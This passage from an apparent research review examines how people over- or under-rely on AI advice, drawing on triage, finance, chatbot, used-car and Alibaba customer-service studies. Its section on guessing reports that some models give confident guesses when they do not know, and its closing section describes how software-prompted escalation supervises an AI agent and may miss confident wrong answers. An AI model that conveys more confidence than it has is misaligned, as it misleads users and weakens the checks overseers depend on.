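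This seems to conflict with the finding that people prefer humans when they have to act. *AI aversion or appreciation* adds to the conflict, as it found a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour. The conflict may arise because studies of "decision-makers" often ask people what they would accept in an imagined situation, which Gelbrich and colleagues would count as an intention.

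The evidence on behaviour is also limited. Only 92 of the 943 results concerned behaviour, and only eight of those involved chatbots. The search for studies ended in June 2023, so most of them predate today's generative models. A statistically non-significant result also does not rule out a small real difference in either direction. On this evidence, customers' stated reluctance probably overstates how often they turn AI down.

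A preference for human advice is a mistake only if the AI's advice was at least as good, so none of these averages measures under-reliance. Measuring it requires cases with known answers.

### Medical advice that did not improve decisions

Medical self-assessment offers such cases, because doctors can judge whether someone with given symptoms needs an ambulance, an appointment or only rest at home. If a model does well on its own but people who use it do badly, the obvious explanation is that they ignored its advice, but they may instead have failed to give it the information it needed.

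In the refund example, the customer might ask the chatbot how long she has to return a kettle but not mention that it is broken. The chatbot gives the 30-day limit, which is correct for an unwanted kettle but wrong for hers. A tester who typed in the full facts would get the 60-day limit. The chatbot therefore performs better in the test than it does for the customer, even though she has not discounted its answer. She would be right to reject the answer she got.

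In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial that excluded this second explanation. They gave each of 600 people in Germany, none of them medical professionals, one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written of their own symptoms. Each participant chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then read advice and chose again. One group read advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had pasted the full description into it, so the model had the same information as the participant. The other group saw results from Ada, a specialised symptom-checking app.

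Among participants who saw ChatGPT's advice, 83% kept their first answer, and accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The 83% includes everyone whose first answer already matched ChatGPT's, so not all of them disregarded the advice. Those who changed their answers did not become more accurate overall. Of these 50 people, 39 chose more urgent care than before. Participants correctly recognised 16.3% of the self-care cases before seeing the advice and only 8.1% afterwards. They recognised more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), but there were too few emergencies to rule out chance.

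This pattern suggests that ChatGPT made some people more cautious than they needed to be. In separate interviews, participants typed in the symptoms themselves. One said they had been fairly sure a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. The interviews also showed why people sometimes set the advice aside. One participant complained that ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor if the symptoms were "new, unexpected", even though they had already described the symptoms.

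The results for Ada are better evidence of under-reliance. Participants who saw its advice improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the same 27 cases, or about 70%, in an earlier test, so participants gained about two-thirds of the improvement they would have made by following it every time.

How much people lose by ignoring a language model's advice depends on how much more accurate the model is than they are. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier studies, reports that language models chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and laypeople in 47% to 62%. Because the ranges overlap, a confident person could reasonably keep their own answer over a weaker model's. Kopka and colleagues ran their trial in March 2024, and newer models may give better advice. If they do, people who learned to distrust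 older models would be rejecting advice that has become worth taking.

### Letting AI manage money

Many consumers say they would not let AI act for them. In April 2026, the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts on behalf of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* asked each person about one of five imagined services, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts. Each service came in three versions. In the first, AI recommends actions and the customer carries them out. In the second, AI can act but must ask permission each time. In the third, AI acts on its own within goals the customer has set.

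The table gives the share of people who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

| | AI recommends | AI acts with permission | AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| People who have used AI | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

The survey doesn't establish that 80% of consumers discount AI too much, because it had no human comparison. Many of the same people might also refuse to let a human adviser switch their insurance without asking. Some of the reluctance has little to do with the quality of the advice. When respondents ranked their main barriers to using AI for money, 59% included distrust of what it would do with their data, and 41% included distrust of the information it provides. In addition, 42% said they preferred to speak to a human about financial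 matters. A human adviser might therefore make AI advice more acceptable. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a European savings bank.

People also expected more mistakes as the AI gained more control. For insurance, the share who thought an AI that only makes recommendations would reduce the chance of a mistake was 25 percentage points higher than the share who thought it would increase it. For an AI that acts on its own, the share who expected more mistakes was higher by 11 points. This expectation may be too pessimistic, but it is a judgment about results, so better evidence could change it.

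Stated willingness is also a poor guide to behaviour. Respondents judged a service they could not try from a paragraph that gave no price, provider's name or record of accuracy. Everyone saw the three versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have drawn attention to the loss of control and made the third version less appealing than it would have been alone. People may also say yes to a service and never sign up for it. Schaap and colleagues cite research in which a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used the advice they received.

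The survey also asked what people had done after using AI to choose financial products. Across six types of product, 2% to 6% said they had ignored its advice, 14% to 25% said they had followed it, and 62% to 80% said they had compared it with other information. These figures are self-reported, and respondents could give more than one answer, so someone who checked the advice and then acted on it might have mentioned only the checking. The figures also cover only people who had already decided to consult AI. Outright rejection seems to be rare in that group, so if consumers lose a lot by discounting AI, more of that loss probably comes from not consulting it at all.

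### Why customers avoid chatbots

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, studied how people decide whether to use a chatbot at all. They first surveyed 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents. But more than three-quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used a live agent. The figures rely on people's memories, and people may have taken different kinds of requests to chatbots and live agents. Even so, a customer with this experience has good reason to be wary of the chatbot.

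Avoiding a chatbot is not strictly under-reliance, because the customer never sees an output that could be right or wrong. It can still be a costly mistake, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose a live agent always solves the problem, and a customer whom the chatbot fails has to join the same queue as everyone else. Let *b* be the time spent with the chatbot, *h* the total time needed to reach and talk to an agent, and *p* the chance that the chatbot succeeds. Starting with the chatbot takes *b* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. This is less than *h* only when

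*p* > *b* / *h*

If reaching and talking to a human agent takes 15 minutes, a chatbot that succeeds 38% of the time is worth trying only if the attempt takes less than 5.7 minutes. With an 80% success rate, the limit rises to 12 minutes. The customer also needs to know the success rate for her kind of request, because a chatbot that fails most of the time overall might still answer nearly every question about refund limits.

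Kagan and colleagues then tested whether people choose the faster option. In the first experiment, 597 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks each made 33 choices between a live agent and a chatbot that might pass them on to an agent. They knew the chatbot's success rate and all the waiting times, and had to sit through three of their choices before collecting a fixed payment and leaving. Some participants saw the same choices without mention of chatbots or agents. For others, the researchers also removed the uncertainty, so one option always had two stages and the other always had one.

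Someone who wanted only to save time would have picked the two-stage option in 5.5 of every 11 choices. Even with no uncertainty and no mention of a chatbot, participants picked it 4.47 times when the waits were short and 4.32 times when they were twice as long. They picked it even less often when the second stage was uncertain. The researchers call this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion" because the chatbot works like a receptionist who deals with some requests and passes on the rest.

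The labels "chatbot" and "live agent" mattered less. They made no detectable difference when waits were short, but reduced use of the chatbot when waits were longer. In two preliminary tests where the chatbot and the agent performed identically, 56 of 113 people and 49 of 100 people chose the agent. A real conversation may have a larger effect than labels alone, however. In a later experiment, research assistants played the live agents in an actual chat, and participants avoided the chatbot somewhat more.

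Choosing the slower option can be reasonable. A customer with a train to catch may prefer a certain 15-minute wait to a gamble between 5 minutes and 20, and many people dislike explaining a problem twice. But some participants seem to have misjudged the times. When the researchers displayed the average total time for each option, the share choosing the chatbot rose by up to 20 percentage points in the version with longer waits. The choices remained mathematically the same, so a stable preference for certainty cannot explain all of the original avoidance of the chatbot.

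When waits were short, it also helped if the chatbot said when it could not handle a request instead of always suggesting a solution. Participants who had used chatbots outside the experiment chose them more often than those who had not. Customers who avoid chatbots because older ones failed them may therefore be slow to notice that newer ones are better.

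## The view that telling good output from bad matters more than how often people follow it

Some researchers think that both of these views aim at the wrong target. A warning that makes people follow AI less often will save them from some wrong outputs, but it will also cost them some right ones. Encouraging people to follow AI more often does the reverse. On this third view, people need better discrimination between outputs, which means telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting on the difference. (The word has nothing to do here with unfair treatment of groups.)

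In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue that a person and an AI system together can outperform either one alone only if the person accepts the AI's right recommendations and overrides its wrong ones. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Trading one error for the other

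The employee in the 100-case refund example followed 70% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. A general warning about AI mistakes might lower both rates by 10 points, and a general reassurance might raise both by 10. The table compares these effects with better discrimination, where the employee follows more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones.

| | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right final decisions |
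|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 40% | 67 |
| After a blunt warning | 40% | 30% | 63 |
| After a blunt reassurance | 20% | 50% | 71 |
| With better discrimination | 20% | 30% | 77 |

The warning and the reassurance each swap one error for the other, but the reassurance still improves the result. If the AI is right in a share *p* of the disagreements, raising both rates of following by *d* changes the share of right final decisions by

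(2*p* − 1)*d*

With *p* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.1, that is four more right decisions in 100. So the claim that only getting better at telling good output from bad helps is too strong. When the AI is right in most disagreements, people will decide better if they follow it more, even if they learn nothing about which outputs to doubt. When it is wrong in most of them, a general warning to rely on it less will help.

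Still, only getting better at telling good output from bad reduces both errors at once. An employee who cannot tell them apart can do no better than the 70 right decisions that come from following every output.

This count gives every error the same weight, but errors are often not equally bad. A bank may want its staff to question many legitimate payments to stop one large fraud. That bank would be right to prefer the warning, even though its staff would make more mistakes in total.

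### Judging used-car prices

Mishra and colleagues tested whether showing people more of an AI system's reasoning helps them tell good output from bad. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not deal in them. Each participant looked at 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers.

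GPT-5.1, a generative model, gave an overall verdict on each car. The researchers chose listings so that this verdict was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, or both.

| What participants saw | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts | Right final decisions |
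|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Plus an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Plus both | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Participants who saw the most information made more correct decisions than those who saw the least, but they did so by agreeing with the AI more often. They followed its correct verdicts about 10 percentage points more often and its wrong verdicts about 8 points more often. The gap between how often people followed correct and wrong verdicts, which shows how well they told the two apart, was about 12 points in both groups.

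Adding separate verdicts reduced under-reliance from 30% to 25% but raised over-reliance from 58% to 64%. Adding explanations reduced under-reliance by about as much, while over-reliance rose from 60% to 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases across the experiment. They rejected a right verdict in 20.8% of all cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, so overriding introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. Because the AI was right three times out of four, overriding at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected. Participants therefore had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but not enough to make up for the right verdicts they rejected. Following every verdict would have made 75% of decisions right, a higher share than any of the four groups achieved.

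"Overriding" here means only giving a different answer from the AI's. The researchers did not record participants' judgments before showing them the AI's answer, and no group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show how many of the wrong answers the AI caused.

Seeing the separate verdicts influenced participants only when the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, it raised the share of right verdicts that participants followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong verdicts they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. But agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

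In some real systems, disagreement between parts of a model does predict errors, so a display like this one could be more useful there. But people would have to know what the disagreement means, and nobody had told these participants.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that neither addition helped because both described how the model had reached its verdict and gave no further evidence about the car. They point to other studies in which people became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones after seeing how likely an output was to be correct, or where the AI tended to go wrong. The red highlighting that helped some car buyers find a wrong measurement worked in a similar way.

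People can also get better at telling good output from bad without any change in the model, as participants did in Shaw and Nave's reasoning test when they earned money for right answers and received immediate feedback. The used-car participants received a fixed payment and no feedback, so they had less reason to look closely and no chance to learn. Each of them also saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

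### Declining to answer

A model could give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, which would leave people with fewer wrong outputs to catch. This might also change how people treat the answers they do get.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied that second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their study, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each decision had four or five options, of which two were good and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI always recommended a good option.

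On two of the middle four tasks, one group saw only "No advice available" instead of a recommendation from the AI. The researchers had told this group that the AI gives recommendations when it judges them beneficial, but they actually chose the two tasks at random. The other group received advice on all eight tasks. Both groups received advice on the last two tasks, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

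The effect depended on how participants rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 38.2% switched when the AI had always given advice and 53.3% when it had sometimes declined. Among everyone else, the figure fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. The difference came from participants' confidence rather than their competence, because their accuracy before the advice did not predict how they responded to an AI that sometimes declined.

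Not all of this switching corrected a mistake, because some participants had already chosen one good option and moved to the other. In cases where self-rated experts had started with a bad option, the two groups took the AI's advice about equally often before it first declined to give any (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the group whose AI sometimes declined took the advice 67% of the time, while the other group's rate fell to 41%. Declining seems to have kept confident people from starting to ignore the advice. Under-reliance was therefore lower among self-rated experts, though it may have been slightly higher among everyone else. Over-reliance could not occur because the advice was never wrong.

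Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, since self-rated experts found the tasks less tiring when the AI sometimes declined. However, they estimate that lower effort raised the rate at which experts accepted advice by only about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15 points.

A business would normally want its assistant to decline to answer when its confidence is low, rather than at random. In the 100-case refund example, suppose the employee keeps the first judgment whenever the assistant declines. Withholding a wrong output then prevents an error in the 40% of cases where the employee would have followed it, while withholding a right output causes an error in the 70% of cases where the employee would have followed that. Declining therefore improves decisions only if about 64% or more of the withheld outputs would have been wrong. This threshold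 is lower if the employee can pass the case to a colleague who knows the answer.

### How often models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm counts how often it guessed instead of declining. The rates below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), except the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

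A guessing rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. If *c* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *g* is its guessing rate, the share of its answers that are wrong is

(1 − *c*)*g* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*g*)

The last two columns show the formula's results for hard questions, half of which a model can answer correctly without guessing, and for easy ones, where that share is 95%. Both percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each model guesses at the same rate on hard and easy questions.

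| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, hard questions | Wrong answers, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 37% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 33% | 2.6% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 4% | 0.2% |

Whether a consumer should check an answer depends on this share and on what is at stake. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is wrong is greater than the cost of checking divided by the loss from a wrong answer. If the kettle refund is worth £40 and looking up the returns policy takes £2 worth of effort, the customer should check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. She should therefore check answers to hard questions from every model in the table except Gemini 4 Argon, but need not check answers to easy ones. If £4,000 were at stake, the threshold would be 0.05%,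 and she should check every model's answers.

The customer may not know whether she has asked about something obscure to the chatbot. A question about a small shop's returns policy sounds simple, but the policy may be obscure to a general chatbot. The shop's own chatbot may do much better if it looks up the policy before answering. A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would never guess. But the customer can see when a model has declined and ask someone else, whereas a guess looks like any other answer.

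### Asking clarifying questions

The customer with the kettle might ask how long she has to return it without mentioning that it is broken. A chatbot that asks "Is it faulty?" can then give her the right deadline. Questions like this should reduce wrong answers, but people may check the answers that follow less carefully.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as planning a trip to New York or buying a car. Each task had three fixed requirements. The assistant's answer met all three in one task and broke one in each of the other two. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and adapted its answer to their replies. In a smart lock task, for example, it asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. One faulty answer respected that preference but recommended a lock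 that would take two weeks to arrive, when the task required installation within one week.

Participants could accept an answer as it was or select parts they wanted changed.

| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

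People accepted more of both kinds of answer, and the gap between the two hardly changed (22 points without questions, 24 with them). The used-car experiment showed the same pattern. Participants also felt that the assistant understood their needs better, and they saw less need to double-check it, although they did not report trusting it more.

Zheng and colleagues decline to call these changes over-reliance or under-reliance, because a person may ask for revisions to a correct answer out of preference. Part of the rise in acceptance was probably a real benefit. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%, which suggests the answers suited people better.

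More specific measures of over-reliance changed in the expected direction, but the differences could be due to chance. Participants left the faulty paragraph alone in 57% of cases without questions and 66% with them, and described the fault in writing in 38% and 30%, respectively. So over-reliance probably rose and under-reliance probably fell, but the evidence for either is weaker than it appears from the acceptance rates.

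The comparison among people who had answered questions is more worrying. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. After telling the assistant that they would install the lock themselves, people may have felt that installation was settled and paid less attention to the delivery date. The paragraph may also have looked right because it matched their choice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

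Even when participants later said they had noticed the fault, they had left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Some of them may have been mistaken about what they had noticed, because they answered after the researchers had explained the faults.

Asking questions could still help consumers, because in real use it could prevent some faulty answers. The experiment could not show this benefit because the researchers fixed the number of faulty answers in advance. People accepted 52% of the faulty answers they received after questions, compared with 39% without questions. At those rates, if questions cut the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter, fewer people would accept one. Asking whether the kettle is faulty might easily achieve that, because the right answer depends on the reply, but asking about her favourite colour of kettle would not.

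### Explanations and evidence

In the used-car experiment, explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not help them catch errors. *Show me the evidence* reports an experiment in which people could also read the documents behind the AI's verdict. Each of the 208 participants saw a language model's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and for each one participants chose either to use it or to do more research.

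The first group saw only the verdict and the model's confidence as a percentage. The second also read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read an explanation of why the confidence was high or low.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment found no clear change in over-reliance or under-reliance. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

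All three groups told good output from bad much better than the car buyers did, with gaps of 37 to 39 points. The evidence may be the reason, but the experiment does not establish this because every participant could read it. The tasks also differed, since participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research, while the car buyers had to commit to an answer.

*Show me the evidence* summarises an earlier question-answering study that offers better evidence about sources. Participants over-relied less on a language model's answers when the answers listed sources. But they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so the links may have worked mainly by looking credible. The study's researchers had checked that the sources were accurate, and a link to a poor source might reassure people just as well.

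People read much more when the evidence was one click away in the same window. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. A shop that wants customers to check its chatbot's answers could show the relevant line of the returns policy next to each one. Explanations of credit decisions are easier to check in one respect, because applicants know their own finances.

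Even with the documents open, participants looked for shortcuts. The researchers had removed the source names, and some people treated numbers and statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

Participants also responded strongly to the model's stated certainty, using 63% of its verdicts when certainty was above 50% and 47% when it was below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The percentage was therefore no guide to which verdicts to believe, just as agreement was no guide for the car buyers. Since people are ready to act on stated certainty, an accurate measure could do a lot of good, but a misleading one could do as much harm.

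### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to handle uncertainty. These documents set out aims and do not measure effects on users.

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's Claude models should not encourage people to rely on them when this is not in people's interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who wants to improve their skills may not be.

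This test differs from counting cases of over-reliance. A customer could reasonably endorse letting a chatbot compare kettles for her without checking its answers, even though it will sometimes be wrong. She would probably not endorse doing the same for a pension. The model has to distinguish these cases, often from very little information.

The document also asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or does not know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. If it does not help with all or part of a task, it should say so, although it need not give a reason. If a chatbot will not answer a customer's question, the customer would then at least know to ask elsewhere. Businesses that build products on Claude may tell it to decline certain questions, but not to give false information that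 could deceive users.

Askell and Carlsmith also warn against too much caution. They count needless refusals, excessive warnings and vague answers to financial or legal questions as failures. Their aim is close to the third view, since they want the model to signal doubt only where there is reason for it. A warning on every answer would not help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised. They include expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. These are "guidelines", the rules that developers and users can override most easily, so a business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model has some room to change them. Rules against lying to users and flattering them rank higher.

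Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. These tests can show whether a model expresses uncertainty or asks a question when it should, but not whether customers who read its answers catch more errors. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a model could ask good questions and still lead people to check less.

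Models also fall short of these aims. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Both companies want their models to be open about uncertainty, but in Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on at least half of the questions they could not answer correctly.

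## Whether employees check AI output before it reaches the customer

A front-line employee who reads a model's wrong answer first can stop it from reaching the customer. The three views predict different behaviour. If people follow AI too readily, employees will pass on its mistakes; if people discount it too readily, employees will leave good suggestions unused; and if people mainly struggle to tell good output from bad, employees will use right and wrong suggestions about equally often. The most direct evidence comes from two field experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which researchers could see what employees did in real customer conversations.

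### An assistant that drafts replies

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied employees who handle refunds, exchanges and similar problems by chat on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave a generative assistant to 2,895 randomly selected employees and withheld it from another 3,045. All had been in the job for less than a year.

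Early in a chat, the assistant shows the employee a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The employee can send this text with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. The customer sees only what the employee sends.

Employees who had the assistant sent a suggestion unchanged in 17.1% of chats and edited one in 4.4%. In the other 78.5%, they used none. About 18% of employees never used the assistant, while about 6% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, employees sent unchanged suggestions more often but edited ones about as often as before. They may have been checking less as they got used to the assistant, or they may have been learning which suggestions needed no changes.

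### The effect of access and the effect of use

Because most suggestions went unused, Ni and colleagues report two kinds of result. The effect of access is the difference between employees who had the assistant, whether or not they used it, and employees who did not have it. The effect of use is the estimated change if an employee went from using suggestions in none of their chats to using them in all.

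Simply comparing chats with and without suggestions would not measure the effect of use, because employees might save the assistant for easy cases. The researchers instead relied on the random assignment, in effect dividing the effect of access by the amount of use that access caused:

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use

Access to the AI raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and raised the share of an employee's chats that used it from zero to 22.8%. The effect of using the AI in a chat is therefore 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points.

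| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of dissatisfied customers | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Share who return with the same problem within three days | no change | no change |

About 38% of chats led to a repeat contact within three days, with or without the assistant. If employees had passed on many new mistakes, more customers would probably have come back. But repeat contacts are a crude measure of mistakes. If an employee sends the customer with the faulty kettle the wrong 30-day limit and she believes it, she will not come back, and the shop will count her problem as solved.

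The division also assumes that the assistant makes no difference unless the employee sends or edits its text. That would be wrong if an employee read the diagnosis, found it useful and typed their own reply. To test the assumption, Ni and colleagues looked at employees who had the assistant but never used it, and found no statistically significant effects. This result supports the assumption more for speed than for ratings. The estimated effect on these employees' ratings was +0.039, almost as large as the +0.042 for everyone with access, though too imprecise to rule out chance. The higher ratings may therefore not be due entirely to the suggestions that employees sent.

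### What the unused suggestions were worth

An adherence rate of about 21% may overstate under-reliance, because some of the unused suggestions may have been wrong and leaving a correct one unused can be harmless. For example, if the assistant correctly suggests telling a customer that she has 60 days to return a faulty kettle, an employee might type the same thing in their own words. The customer gets the same information, but the system records the suggestion as unused.

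To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which suggestions were right and what the employee would have written alone. Ni and colleagues roughly estimated whether a suggestion was right by checking whether it matched the kind of problem, such as a refund or a repair, that the employee had to record at the end of each chat. They used keywords to identify the kind of problem each suggestion was about.

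Employees used suggestions in 22.8% of chats where the suggestion's category matched that of the recorded problem and 19.1% where it did not. They were somewhat selective, but the gap was less than 4 percentage points, compared with about 12 among the people who judged used-car prices. These rates imply that about a third of all suggestions, and about three in ten of those employees used, did not match the recorded problem.

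The true gap between right and wrong suggestions could be larger, because the measure is noisy. More than three-quarters of the chats were about refunds, so a suggestion could easily match the category and still give the wrong time limit. Conversely, the researchers usually counted generic text such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch, although sending it is harmless. An employee might also have picked the final category because the assistant suggested it.

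Employees left 81% of the mismatched suggestions unused, so on this evidence they were not passing on most of the assistant's mistakes. But they also left 77% of the matching suggestions unused. Customers were protected mostly because employees seldom used the assistant, and that protection will weaken if use keeps rising.

When employees used the assistant, customers also gave them less information to check its output against. Customers sent shorter messages, more brief replies such as "yes" or "okay", and about 0.1 fewer pictures per chat, compared with an average of 0.89. A photograph of a broken part could show an employee that the diagnosis is wrong.

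### Employees who were already good

The effects differed greatly between employees. Ni and colleagues sorted employees into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by an estimated 0.28 points in the top fifth. In the top fifth, the share of customers who came back within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

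Over-reliance probably does not explain the decline. The top fifth of employees used suggestions in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the bottom fifth, and were about as selective. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how the best employees worked. Such disruption can make service worse even when employees catch the AI's mistakes. Taobao staff handle several chats at once, and top employees who used the assistant appeared to spend more time away in other chats and took longer to reply in the later stages, when the assistant was no longer involved. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes.

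The size of the decline is doubtful, however. Some employees in the top fifth had probably been lucky with their customers before the experiment, so their ratings would have fallen anyway, just as some ratings in the bottom fifth would have risen. The reported estimates adjust for daily changes common to all employees but list no separate trend for each fifth. They also resemble the raw changes among employees who had the assistant, whose ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98 in the bottom fifth and fell from 4.01 to 3.85 in the top fifth. If the estimates are taken literally, a top employee who used the assistant in every chat would lose 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot for a tool that drafts a couple of lines near the start. The rise in repeat contacts is harder to explain by earlier luck, because the researchers did not sort employees by repeat contacts.

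Evidence from another company gives some support for a smaller decline. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support employees of a large American software firm as it introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. With the assistant, employees resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced employees gained most, about 30%. The most skilled employees became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

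Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employees who followed the suggestions more closely gained more productivity, and that employees followed them more closely over time. This does not prove that following more suggestions makes an employee more productive, because people may follow an assistant more closely when its suggestions suit their work. The most skilled employees also followed it more over time, even though its suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. This is evidence that people follow AI too readily, since these employees were the best able to do without it.

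Software outages helped test whether employees were only passing along the assistant's text. When the assistant was unexpectedly unavailable, employees who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, which should help them notice when a later one is wrong, although the study did not measure how many errors employees caught.

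### An AI agent with a person watching

In the second Alibaba experiment, the AI wrote to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 Taobao workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For 302 workers, an AI agent handled a small set of standard requests while the worker supervised and could take over. These workers handled all their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

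In chats the agent was eligible to handle, customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The chats were about 15% shorter, and the number of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days showed no clear change.

An escalation is the transfer of a case from the AI to a person. There were three kinds:

- In a technical escalation, monitoring software detects that the request is beyond the AI's abilities, for example because the customer has changed the subject.
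- In an emotional escalation, the software detects that the customer is frustrated or has begun to doubt the service.
- In a worker-initiated escalation, the supervisor takes over before the software raises an alarm.

To see how well each kind worked, Wang and colleagues took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and compared each with a similar one that a person had handled from the beginning.

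| | Share of chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker-initiated escalation | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives the changes in length as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but those are differences in logarithms. The table converts them to percentages.)

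A person took over 65% of these chats, but supervisors started only 19% of the takeovers themselves, and the software prompted the rest. Supervision in this system therefore depended heavily on these prompts, and a confident wrong answer may not trigger one if it neither confuses nor annoys the customer.

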